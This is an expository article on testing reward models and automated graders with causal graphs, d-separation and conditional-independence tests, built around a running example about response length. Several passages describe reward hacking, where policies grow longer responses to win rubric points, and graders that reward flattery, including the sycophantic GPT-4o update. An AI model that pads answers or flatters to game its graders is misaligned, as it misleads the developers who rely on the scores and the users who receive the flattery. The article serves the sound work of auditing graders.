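# Using causal graphs to test reward models and automated graders

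## Reward models, automated graders and causal graphs

A reward model is a program that has learned from records of people's preferences to give a language model's responses numerical scores. Developers use the scores to train and rank other models. Reward models are one kind of automated grader, which is any program that scores responses in place of a person. Developers use automated graders because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a language model in training produces far more text than anyone could read.

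People who trust a grader assume that good responses score high because they are good, and that length or flattery alone doesn't raise a score. A causal graph represents these assumptions about what causes scores as variables with arrows between them, precisely enough to test them against data.

### How a grader produces a score

The raw material for a reward model is a set of preference pairs. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

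$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the two responses score 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives the first response a probability of 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73, of winning.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the standard method, which *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step, each pair has a loss of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

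The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) conclude in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference data can't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt would fit the choices equally well. Comparing a score of 12 on one prompt with a score of 9 on another therefore gives little evidence about which response is better.

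Once trained, the reward model takes the place of the people. The policy (the language model, with its prompt and settings, that produces the responses) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

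Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this movement. The objective includes the score but has no term for quality.

An LLM judge needs no preference training of its own. It is an ordinary language model with a grading prompt, and it usually gives either a rating, say from 1 to 10, or a choice between two responses. A choice can carry a degree of confidence too. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show a language model the prompt and two responses with the labels A and B, and take the probability that its next token is "A" as the probability that A is better. (Theirs is a model that they trained for ranking, but the same reading works for a judge.)

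Other judges use a rubric. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each one. The score is the total for the criteria met, compared with the maximum possible (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

### Three kinds of misspecification

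A grader is misspecified when what it measures or depends on differs from what people assume. Misspecification can come from the labels, the grader, or a change of policy.

Labels go wrong when they reflect something besides quality. People may like a response because it agrees with them, or mistake a tidy list for a careful answer. Wang and colleagues draw this as an arrow straight from the spurious attribute (a feature such as length or flattery, which should not in itself change the score) to the human label. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly also learns the bias. The Skywork preference collection, on which many open reward models train, may contain this bias. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that when only one response was list-like, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. That isn't proof of bias,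 since a list may well be the better answer to many questions, but the pairs don't record whether annotators chose a response for its list or its content.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the fault to an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the ratings were an imperfect measure of quality. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in check. Offline evaluations and a trial with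 a small number of users had produced good results, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update on the basis of the good results.

A grader's scores can also depend on features besides quality that don't affect the human judgements it is meant to reproduce. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Across the five features, the mean correlation between the feature and the rater's choices was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a strong reward model. LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. The reward models were close to people on flattery and went wrong mainly on jargon and vagueness.

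Newer reward models still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each could answer correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer about 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The feature at fault may also be one that nobody would think to check. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing a reward signal that favoured goblins.

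Finally, the relation between score and quality can shift when the policy changes, even if the labels and the grader stay the same. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a training run in which responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the criteria that award points for including something, while criteria about leaving something out had almost no relation to length. Longer responses also contain more factual claims, each with some risk of error, so the same score may reflect a different level of quality late in training than at the start. The evidence is correlational, and the paper doesn't claim to show that the rubric caused the growth, but the relation between score and quality could shift whatever the cause. Validating the grader only on early responses would therefore test it on much shorter text than the policy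 later writes.

### The language of causal graphs

A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, with each arrow running from a direct cause to its effect. An arrow from A to B means that changing A, with everything else in the graph held fixed, can change B. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting variable. Much of a graph's content is in its missing arrows, since leaving out an arrow means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another.

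Two variables can be associated even if neither affects the other, and the graph shows when to expect this. Every path through a graph is made of a few small patterns.

In a *chain*, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. Suppose one policy writes longer responses than another, and longer responses score higher. The chain is policy → length → score, and it makes policy and score associated. Holding length fixed, which means comparing only responses of the same length, removes the association along this path.

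In a *common cause*, or fork, one variable affects two others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who use a chatbot and also rate it. Experts ask about niche topics, so they receive answers full of jargon, and they also tend to like detailed answers. Across all users, jargon will correlate with approval even if nobody likes jargon itself. Expertise is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlated though neither affects the other. Holding expertise fixed removes this source of correlation.

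In a *collider*, two variables affect a third, as in quality → score ← length. Holding the third variable fixed can create an association between the other two. Suppose that quality and length are unrelated, and that the score is quality plus a bonus for length. Among responses that scored 7, one that got 2 points from its length has a quality of 5, and one that got none has a quality of 7, so the longer responses are worse. Holding fixed a variable that the score affects does the same, so the pattern can also appear in a dataset of responses that a developer kept because they scored well.

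The rule of *d-separation* puts these patterns together. Pick two variables, and a set of other variables to hold fixed. The set blocks a path between the two if either of these is true:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set.

If the set blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them. They are then conditionally independent, meaning that once the set is held fixed, neither carries any information about the other. This holds in every probability distribution that the graph can represent, however strong the arrows are, so one can read it off the graph without estimating anything.

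D-separation lets us infer independences in the data from the graph. Inferring the graph from the data requires a further assumption, *faithfulness*, which is that variables are independent only where d-separation implies it. This rules out effects that cancel exactly. Suppose a new policy writes responses 200 words longer than the old one's, the grader adds 0.01 points per word, and the new responses lose 2 points for lower quality. The gain and the loss cancel, so average scores don't change, and someone who sees no difference may conclude that the change of policy had no effect on scores, when it affected them through both length and quality.

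Exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence in most natural systems. It is more plausible in graders, because developers adjust them until unwanted correlations shrink. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained on data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers, and several now penalise verbosity instead. A grader that shifts from favouring long answers to penalising them passes through a point where the correlation between length and score is close to zero.

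### The running example

Five variables are enough to state the central dispute. M is the policy. Q is latent quality, the property that the grader is meant to measure and that nobody observes directly. L is the length of the response, S the grader's score and H a human label. The policy affects both how good and how long its responses are, and quality affects both the score and the label:

$$M \to Q, \qquad M \to L, \qquad Q \to S, \qquad Q \to H, \qquad L \overset{?}{\longrightarrow} S.$$

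The last arrow is disputed. If it is absent, length has no direct effect on the score, and any association between the two must come from the policy, along the path L ← M → Q → S. A policy that writes long, good responses will produce such an association even when the grader is perfectly fair. If the arrow is present, padding a response may raise or lower its score even though its quality stays the same. On school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them so heavily that a concise wrong answer could score higher.

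The three kinds of misspecification have their places in this picture. Labels that reflect length would need an arrow from L to H. A grader that uses length has the arrow from L to S. And given that arrow, a shift in the relation between score and quality follows as soon as a policy learns to pad, since two policies of equal quality will then receive different scores. (Such a shift can have other causes as well.)

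The graph omits several arrows that could reasonably be included. It has no arrow from L to H, although the thumbs-up case gives reason to doubt that people reward only quality. It also has no arrow from M to S, which assumes that the policy's identity affects the grader only through quality and perhaps length. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward and how typical a response is of a particular language model's style, about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude for some individual models.

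The graph also has no arrow between Q and L, which assumes that within one policy longer responses are neither better nor worse. That is probably the riskiest omission. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of six LLM judges, reports that among answers to the same question, the one that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better. The five-variable graph is a starting point, and any conclusion about the disputed arrow depends on whether the other arrows were rightly left out.

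### Why agreement with human labels does not settle the matter

High agreement with people is the natural check on a grader and is worth having, but it doesn't rule out the disputed arrow. Even a grader that scores responses only by length can agree with people often. Liu and colleagues note that if 80% of the winning responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

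They also prove something more general. When the spurious attribute and the real signal are perfectly correlated in the training data, no amount of that data can show which of them drives the label. A small example in terms of the running graph shows why. Suppose that in every available response the length in words is exactly $L = 100Q + 50$, and compare two graders:

$$S_1 = 2Q, \qquad S_2 = Q + 0.01L - 0.5.$$

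Both graders give a score of 6 to a 350-word response with quality 3. Their scores also match on every other response, so they agree equally well with human labels, whatever those labels are. But only the second grader has the arrow from length (L) to score (S). If a new policy adds 300 words of padding and leaves quality at 3, the first grader still gives 6, while the second gives 9.

In real data the correlation is imperfect, so the two graders will disagree somewhere. But the cases where they disagree, such as short and excellent answers or long and empty ones, may be rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. A complete answer usually needs some length, so examples that are both complete and succinct are scarce, and separating strongly correlated features takes a lot of data. An overall agreement rate averages over cases that mostly don't distinguish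 the two graders.

The labels may also be at fault. If people give some credit for length, a grader with the arrow from length to score will agree with them better than a grader without it, so choosing the grader with the highest agreement selects for the fault. Replacing the people with a panel of other LLM judges does not help much. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) stress in *CARE* that the judges' errors tend to be correlated, because shared influences such as a taste for verbosity act on many judges at once. Averaging the judges' scores does not remove this shared error.

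Measuring the correlation between length and score directly leaves the same question open. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses received higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.18 overall and above 0.5 in two categories of prompt. The judges may respond to length, or long responses may contain more flattery, since praise takes words, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate these explanations. In one category the correlation was slightly negative, which is evidence against length alone explaining the scores, though it may still contribute.

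Deliberately changing the length is better, provided that nothing else changes. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers tried this by asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to clinical cases. The median length of answers from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rose from about 505 characters to about 1,900, and scores rose with length in both models. But as the paper acknowledges, asking for detail adds content as well as words. In the running graph, changing the prompt changes M, which changes both Q and L.

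*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* suggests that there is no causal arrow from length to score, at least for judges that work from a rubric. Within a question, length and score had a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six judges. Yet two families of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, had nearly equal mean scores of 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that the judges reward the criteria an answer covers, and that length is only a proxy for coverage. This is a sensible reading, but it relies on something like faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out. If the wordier writers were slightly worse and the judges slightly rewarded length, the mean scores could also be equal.

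Correcting a grader's scores for answer length can change published rankings. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, reports HealthBench Hard scores both as the grader produced them and after a correction that deducts about 0.78 points for every 100 characters beyond 2,000. KMed-31B's answers averaged roughly 4,100 characters and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 1,700. Working back from those lengths gives uncorrected scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the correction, KMed-31B falls behind both GPT-5.6 Sol, by 25 to 41, and Claude Opus 5.

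The correction assumes that each extra character raises the score by itself. That is fair if the association between length and score comes from the disputed arrow. But if longer answers scored higher because they covered more of what the physicians asked for, the correction removes deserved credit. Comparing long and short answers of equal quality could help distinguish the two cases, but quality is the only unobserved variable in the graph.

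## Deriving checkable predictions from a graph

Although quality is hidden, a missing arrow also has consequences for variables that developers record. D-separation is a routine way to find these consequences.

### From missing arrows to testable statements

A graph's *testable implications* are predictions about observed variables that data can contradict. To derive them, we list every pair of variables that no arrow joins and find the sets of other variables that d-separate each pair. Each set implies that the pair is independent when the variables in the set are held fixed. We then discard every prediction that includes an unobserved variable, whether in the pair or in the set.

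Verma and Pearl (1990) prove in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that some set separates two variables whenever no arrow joins them, so the search for a separating set always succeeds and predictions are lost only in the discarding step. Because every missing arrow gives at least one independence, a graph with fewer arrows is generally easier to falsify, as *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) points out. DAGitty is a program that lists a graph's testable implications automatically.

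Without the disputed arrow, the running graph has five variables and four arrows: M → Q, M → L, Q → S and Q → H. Five variables make ten pairs, so six pairs have no arrow.

| Pair | What separates it | Testable when Q is hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| policy (M) and score (S) | Q | no |
| policy (M) and human label (H) | Q | no |
| score (S) and human label (H) | Q | no |
| quality (Q) and length (L) | M | no |
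| length (L) and score (S) | Q, or M | yes, holding M fixed |
| length (L) and human label (H) | Q, or M | yes, holding M fixed |

The statement a developer would most like to test is that S is independent of L given Q, meaning that length says nothing more about the score once quality is known. There is no data on Q, so that statement has to go. But the only path between length and score is L ← M → Q → S, and holding the policy fixed blocks it just as well. Two predictions survive:

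$$S \perp L \mid M, \qquad H \perp L \mid M.$$

So among the responses of a single policy, length should carry no information about the grader's score or the human label. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), if the relations between the variables are linear, testing such a statement means testing regression coefficients. Here, the coefficient on length should be zero in a regression of score on policy and length.

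The search needs to cover every separating set, not stop at the first. A common shortcut is to list one statement per variable, saying that the variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. The score's direct cause, Q, is hidden, so the statement for the score can't be tested, and someone who looked only there would miss the prediction about length. In this small graph, the shortcut still recovers that prediction from the statement for length, whose direct cause, M, is observed. But the shortcut doesn't always recover every testable prediction. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues, 2024) gives a graph with three hidden variables where only two of these statements can be tested. The graph also implies another independence among the observed variables, and the paper describes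 data that satisfy both statements but violate that independence. It also provides an algorithm that lists the tests needed when some variables are hidden.

The running graph also implies that length is unrelated to the score and the label taken together, which is slightly stronger than the two predictions above. Suppose a grader tracks quality on short responses but gives long ones random scores with the same distribution. Both simpler predictions still hold. Comparing the scores of long and short responses with the same human label would reveal the problem, because the scores would follow the labels only for the short ones.

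### What each fault does to the predictions

Adding an arrow removes predictions. Unless effects happen to cancel, data from the larger graph will violate the predictions that it has lost.

| Change to the graph | S independent of L given M | H independent of L given M |
|---|---|---|
| none | holds | holds |
| add L → S (length sways the grader) | fails | holds |
| add L → H (length sways the human) | holds | fails |
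| add Q → L (better responses are longer) | fails | fails |
| add both L → S and L → H | fails | fails |

If the graph includes the disputed arrow, length and score are directly connected, and conditioning on other variables cannot separate them. The prediction about the human label still holds because the collider at S blocks the new path, L → S ← Q → H. Conditioning on the score would open that path. A developer who looked at human labels only among responses scoring above 7 would therefore find length related to the labels, even though the labelers ignored length.

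An arrow from quality to length invalidates both predictions. It creates the paths L ← Q → S and L ← Q → H, and we can't block either by holding Q fixed because Q is hidden. The predictions may then fail even if the grader is perfectly fair, and what *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found about fuller answers makes this a real possibility.

If length sways both the grader and the human, both predictions fail as well. So these tests can't tell a fair grader whose better responses run longer from an unfair grader checked against equally unfair labels. More data wouldn't help, as a worked example shows. Take the responses of one policy, measure each variable from its average, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent, normally distributed errors of the same size in both cases. In the first case quality has variance 1, and

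$$L = 0.5\,Q + e_L, \qquad S = Q + e_1, \qquad H = Q + e_2,$$

where $e_L$ has variance 0.75, so that length has variance 1. In the second case quality has variance 0.75, length has variance 1 and is unrelated to quality, and

$$S = Q + 0.5\,L + e_1, \qquad H = Q + 0.5\,L + e_2.$$

In both cases, length has a covariance of 0.5 with the score and 0.5 with the label, the score and label have a covariance of 1, and the variances match. If everything is normally distributed, these numbers determine the joint distribution of length, score and label, so the two datasets are statistically identical. Yet padding a response by one unit of length leaves its score unchanged in the first case and raises it by 0.5 in the second.

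### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply exactly the same independences. When every variable is observed, this is true if and only if they join the same pairs of variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and have the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them. Verma and Pearl set out this rule, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) restates it in current terms.

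The chain policy → length → score, the reversed chain policy ← length ← score, and the fork policy ← length → score are equivalent because all three imply that policy and score are independent given length, and imply no other independence. The collider policy → length ← score instead implies that policy and score are independent when nothing is held fixed.

The running graph without the disputed arrow has no colliders. Even if quality were observed, four other graphs would fit the data equally well, including one with the arrows S → Q, Q → H, Q → M and M → L. In that graph, the score causes the quality of the response, which causes the policy. Both graphs imply the same independences in the data, but we can rule this one out because we know that the policy writes the response before the grader scores it.

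If quality were observed, the disputed arrow would be easy to detect. It would join a new pair, and it would make S a collider between Q and L, which have no arrow between them. The difficulty comes from hiding Q. For graphs with hidden variables, Verma and Pearl give a more general criterion, based on which observed pairs some set of observed variables can separate. In the last two rows of the table above, no observed pair can be separated in either graph, so the two graphs imply the same independences among the observed variables, namely none. (With several graders, hidden quality can leave other traces in the data, such as constraints on the sizes of correlations.)

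A failure of only the first prediction is more informative but still has more than one explanation. Suppose responses with bulleted lists are longer, the grader gives lists higher scores, and people are indifferent to them. Lists are then a common cause of length and score. Within one policy, length predicts the score but is unrelated to the label, just as it would be if the grader rewarded length itself. A developer who then penalised length would be correcting for the wrong feature.

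### Adding the prompt

The running graph leaves out the prompt, which affects both the quality and the length of a response. Adding the prompt as a variable X, with arrows X → Q and X → L, opens the path L ← X → Q → S, so holding the policy fixed no longer blocks every path between length and score.

Suppose one policy answers easy questions in 40 words with an average quality of 8, and hard questions in 400 words with an average quality of 5. A grader that reports quality exactly will score the long answers 3 points lower on average. Its scores will violate the prediction that score is independent of length given the policy, and so will accurate human labels, though neither responds to length. The remedy is to hold the prompt fixed as well:

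$$S \perp L \mid M, X, \qquad H \perp L \mid M, X.$$

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also holds the prompt fixed. In its causal model, the true reward is independent of spurious attributes given the prompt and the attributes that determine quality. Another reason to hold the prompt fixed when testing reward models is that preference training doesn't determine the level of the scores on each prompt. The prompt may well therefore have its own arrow to the score, and holding it fixed blocks that path too.

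With one response per prompt, a developer has nothing to compare, because no two responses share both a policy and a prompt. The usual solution would be to sample several responses to each prompt from the same policy and relate length to score within each group. The variation in length then comes from random sampling. This removes the confounding by prompt but not the arrow from quality to length, because one response to a prompt may still cover more than another.

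### Why conditioning on the full text tests nothing

Since responses to one prompt can still differ in quality, another option is to hold the entire text fixed. The text contains everything that determines quality, and developers have all of it. Liu and colleagues derive a statement of this kind from their own graph, which has a prompt, two responses, a quality signal, an artifact (their term for a spurious attribute) and a preference label. If there is no arrow from the artifact to the label, the two are independent given the quality signal, and also given the two responses. Conditioning on the responses seems to avoid the problem that quality is hidden, because anyone can read them.

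The second kind of statement is true of every deterministic reward model, so it can't be used to test one. The score is a fixed function of the prompt and text, $S = r(x, y)$, so holding both fixed makes the score a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. For example, a reward model that counts characters gives every copy of a 350-character response a score of 350. Length and score show no association among those copies, so the model passes even though its score depends only on length.

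The test remains uninformative even if an LLM judge gives varying scores to the same text, because the text's length is still constant. The same applies when the outcome is a human preference. This is also a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument for their training method, which adds responses from other prompts to the training data. In their proof, they assume that an arrow from artifact to label would make the two dependent given the responses. But if the artifact is an exact property of the text, such as its length, the two are independent given the responses with or without the arrow. The method may still work in practice, but this independence can't establish that the method removed the arrow.

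Ordinary d-separation doesn't reveal this problem because it ignores the fact that some variables are exact functions of others. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) describes an extended rule for such cases, called ID-separation, which adds a third condition under which a path is blocked. The path is also blocked if it passes through any variable completely determined by the variables held fixed. When these include the full text and prompt, paths are blocked throughout a reward model's graph, whatever arrows one draws from length to score. The independence would then hold in every version of the graph, so testing it can't distinguish between them.

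A useful test holds fixed something coarser than the text, such as the policy and prompt, so that length and score can both still vary. A numerical summary of the content might also work, but the more detailed it is, the closer it comes to identifying the exact response and the less variation remains to test. *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence* (2026) instead holds length and other recorded characteristics fixed and tests whether the content of a response still helps to predict the feedback, which requires statistical methods suited to text.

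Holding the text fixed is informative when the grader receives something besides the text. If a judge's grading prompt names the model that wrote the response, the same text can receive different scores under different names. A difference in scores would be evidence for an arrow from M to S.

### Many predictions at once

The running graph implies a few testable predictions, but a realistic audit involves many more. Checking ten spurious attributes in each of four policies takes 40 tests. A test at the 5% level rejects a true independence 5% of the time, so if all 40 independences are true, we should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false rejections. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. Rejecting a graph whenever a single prediction fails would therefore mean rejecting most correct graphs.

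One response is to run fewer tests, because many predictions follow from others. For example, if length and list structure together carry no information about the score once the policy is fixed, then length carries none once policy and list structure are fixed. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) describes *basis sets*, collections of independence statements that entail all the rest. Jeong and colleagues use an example graph that implies 35,787 independences when all its variables are observed, and testing 11 of them is enough. When three of the variables are hidden, the graph implies 753 independences among the others, of which 5 need testing.

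Another response is to require stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 tests would need a p-value of 0.125% or less. This keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, but it misses more real faults. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections.

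Both corrections assume that each test has its nominal error rate, but tests of conditional independence often don't. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, generated data from known graphs with nonlinear relations and tested the independences that the true graph implied. The share of false rejections grew with the size of the graph. Even after Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction, up to 20% of the true graph's predictions failed in some settings. A count of failed predictions on real data therefore means little without an estimate of how many would fail for a good graph.

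### Comparing a graph with relabelled copies of itself

Eulig and colleagues use randomly relabelled versions of a graph as a baseline. They first test whether each variable is independent of the variables that it neither affects nor directly depends on, holding its direct causes fixed, and count the failures. They then shuffle the variable names among the graph's positions, keep the arrows in place, and count the failures again on the same data. They usually repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of relabelled graphs with no more failures than the original.

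Comparing a graph with relabelled copies of itself is fairer than comparing it with arbitrary random graphs. A relabelled copy makes the same number of predictions as the original, and each prediction holds fixed as many variables as its counterpart. Tests that hold more variables fixed tend to produce more false alarms, so if unreliable tests inflate the count for the original, they should inflate it for the copies as well.

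The procedure also computes the share of relabelled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original. These graphs make the same predictions as the original, so a large share means that its predictions are too unspecific to test in this way. With a threshold of 5%, the test can't falsify the graph if this share is above 5%. If the share is at most 5%, the graph is falsified when the p-value is above 5% and "corroborated (but not verified)" otherwise.

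The running example is too small for this test. With quality hidden, its prediction is that length is unrelated to score and label once the policy is fixed. Relabelling the four observed variables gives 12 distinct predictions (four choices for the variable in the place of length, and three for the one held fixed). One relabelling in 12, or 8.3%, reproduces the original prediction, which is above the threshold. Adding a second spurious attribute that also depends only on the policy, such as list structure, lowers the share to 1 in 30, which makes the test usable.

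In simulations with 10 to 30 variables, the true graph did better than random at the 1% level in every configuration. The researchers also simulated experts who knew the correct arrows among only some of the variables and guessed the rest. When that share was 60% or less, the test on average falsified the experts' graphs.

They then applied the test to three real datasets. The graph for the cloud application was a working hypothesis about the true graph, and the others were graphs that researchers generally accept.

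| Dataset | Observations | Share of predictions that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| protein signalling in human immune cells | 853 | 8% | 0.03 |
| fuel consumption of cars | 398 | 50% | 0.00 |
| response times in a cloud application | 432 | 22% | 0.00 |

Half of the car graph's predictions failed, yet almost none of its relabelled copies performed as well. A developer who expected about 5% of predictions to fail would have rejected all three graphs. Some graphs do fail the comparison with relabelled copies, as on the protein data, where the graphs that two automatic discovery algorithms produced were not significantly better than random.

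The permutation test tries to reject the hypothesis that the graph is no better than a random relabelling. A significant result therefore shows that the graph has captured something about the data, but not that every arrow is right. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) instead tries to reject the hypothesis that the graph is the true one. Its tests use the principle that a mild anomaly rarely causes an extreme one. If a variable is extremely anomalous while its supposed causes look nearly normal, and the anomaly didn't start at that variable, then the graph has probably given it the wrong causes.

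Orchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on data from a cloud application. They built the candidate graph by reversing the map of which service depends on which, a common way to guess how delays spread. The graph did better than random on the permutation test in every scenario. The outlier tests rejected it more often than chance would explain, and under heavy traffic they rejected it for almost all of the anomalies tested. The researchers cautiously conclude that the graph may be better than random but still not the true one. They also tried a much stricter check, which rejects any graph that is not Markov equivalent to the one a discovery algorithm estimates from the data. In their simulations, this check rejected almost every graph, including the true one.

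For a grader, the main limitation of the permutation test is that it evaluates the graph as a whole. Suppose a graph of policies, attributes and scores makes 40 predictions and 39 of them hold. Most relabelled copies of the graph will fail far more predictions, so the graph will pass easily. But if the failed prediction is that score is independent of length given policy and prompt, the grader may still be rewarding padding. Eulig and colleagues report which predictions fail as well as how many, and a developer worried about length needs to check which ones failed.

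## Testing conditional independence on text and scores

The running graph predicts that length (L) and score (S) are independent once the policy and the prompt are fixed. Their association in real data will never be exactly zero, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when it is too large to be chance. A good rule has a low false-rejection rate (5% is the usual limit) and high *power*, meaning that it often rejects an independence that is false, but it is hard to achieve both.

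### Partial correlation

The simplest approach is to remove whatever the conditioning variable predicts and see what association remains. Suppose the conditioning variable C is the difficulty of the prompt. We fit one straight line that predicts length from difficulty and another that predicts score from difficulty. The errors that the lines leave are called residuals, and the correlation between the two sets of residuals is the *partial correlation*. It also follows from the three ordinary correlations:

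$$\rho_{LS\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{LS} - \rho_{LC}\,\rho_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{LC}^2)(1-\rho_{SC}^2)}}.$$

Suppose harder prompts get longer answers (a correlation of 0.6) and lower scores (−0.5), and length and score correlate at −0.3. The numerator of the partial correlation is −0.3 − 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0, so difficulty accounts for the whole association between length and score.

For jointly normal variables, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, as Shah and Peters note in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). For other variables, partial correlation can mislead. Suppose a policy writes 100 words on easy and hard prompts and 300 words on medium ones, and the grader gives 5 to the short answers and 8 to the long ones. If difficulty is coded as 1, 2 and 3, and there are as many easy prompts as hard ones,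 a linear regression of either length or score on difficulty has a slope of zero. The regressions therefore remove none of the variation due to difficulty, and the residuals are perfectly correlated. Yet length and score are conditionally independent given difficulty, because neither varies among prompts of the same difficulty.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also uses partial correlation, comparing the correlation between LLM judges' scores and human ratings before and after controlling for response length. It treats this as a robustness check rather than a causal analysis, and that caution is justified. If better responses are longer, controlling for length removes some of the agreement that comes from quality, so a drop in the correlation doesn't show that the judge rewards length.

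### Correlating the residuals of better predictions

Shah and Peters propose replacing the straight lines with whatever regression method suits the data. Their test, the *generalised covariance measure* (GCM), has four steps:

1. Predict length from the conditioning variables, and subtract the prediction from the actual length.
2. Do the same for the score.
3. For each response $i$, multiply the two residuals to get $R_i$.
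4. Compute $T = \sqrt{n}\,\bar{R}/\mathrm{sd}(R)$, where $n$ is the number of responses, and reject at the 5% level if $T$ is beyond ±1.96.

If length and score are independent given the conditioning variables, and the predictions are good, the products average about zero. If responses that are longer than predicted also tend to score higher than predicted, the average is positive.

The GCM divides by the standard deviation of the products, which also fixes another problem with partial correlation. Suppose that lengths and scores both vary more on open-ended prompts than on factual ones, though they are unrelated on any given prompt. Large length residuals and large score residuals then tend to occur on the same prompts, so their products vary more than the usual partial correlation test assumes. In an example from Shah and Peters, the two residuals are independent noise terms multiplied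 by the same standard normal variable. The products have three times the assumed variance, so in large samples a partial correlation test that should reject 5% of the time rejects about 26% of the time.

The GCM still depends on good predictions. Poor ones leave some of the conditioning variables' influence in both sets of residuals, and this shared influence looks like dependence. The requirement is fairly mild, because an error in predicting length matters mainly where it coincides with an error in predicting score. Formally, the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors must shrink faster than $1/n$.

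This can still fail in practice. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) studies a more flexible test that has the GCM as nearly a special case. In two simulated settings, the test falsely rejected conditional independence 21% and 10% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and the paper traces the excess to regression errors. More test data with the same regressions makes this worse, because the test becomes precise enough to detect those errors.

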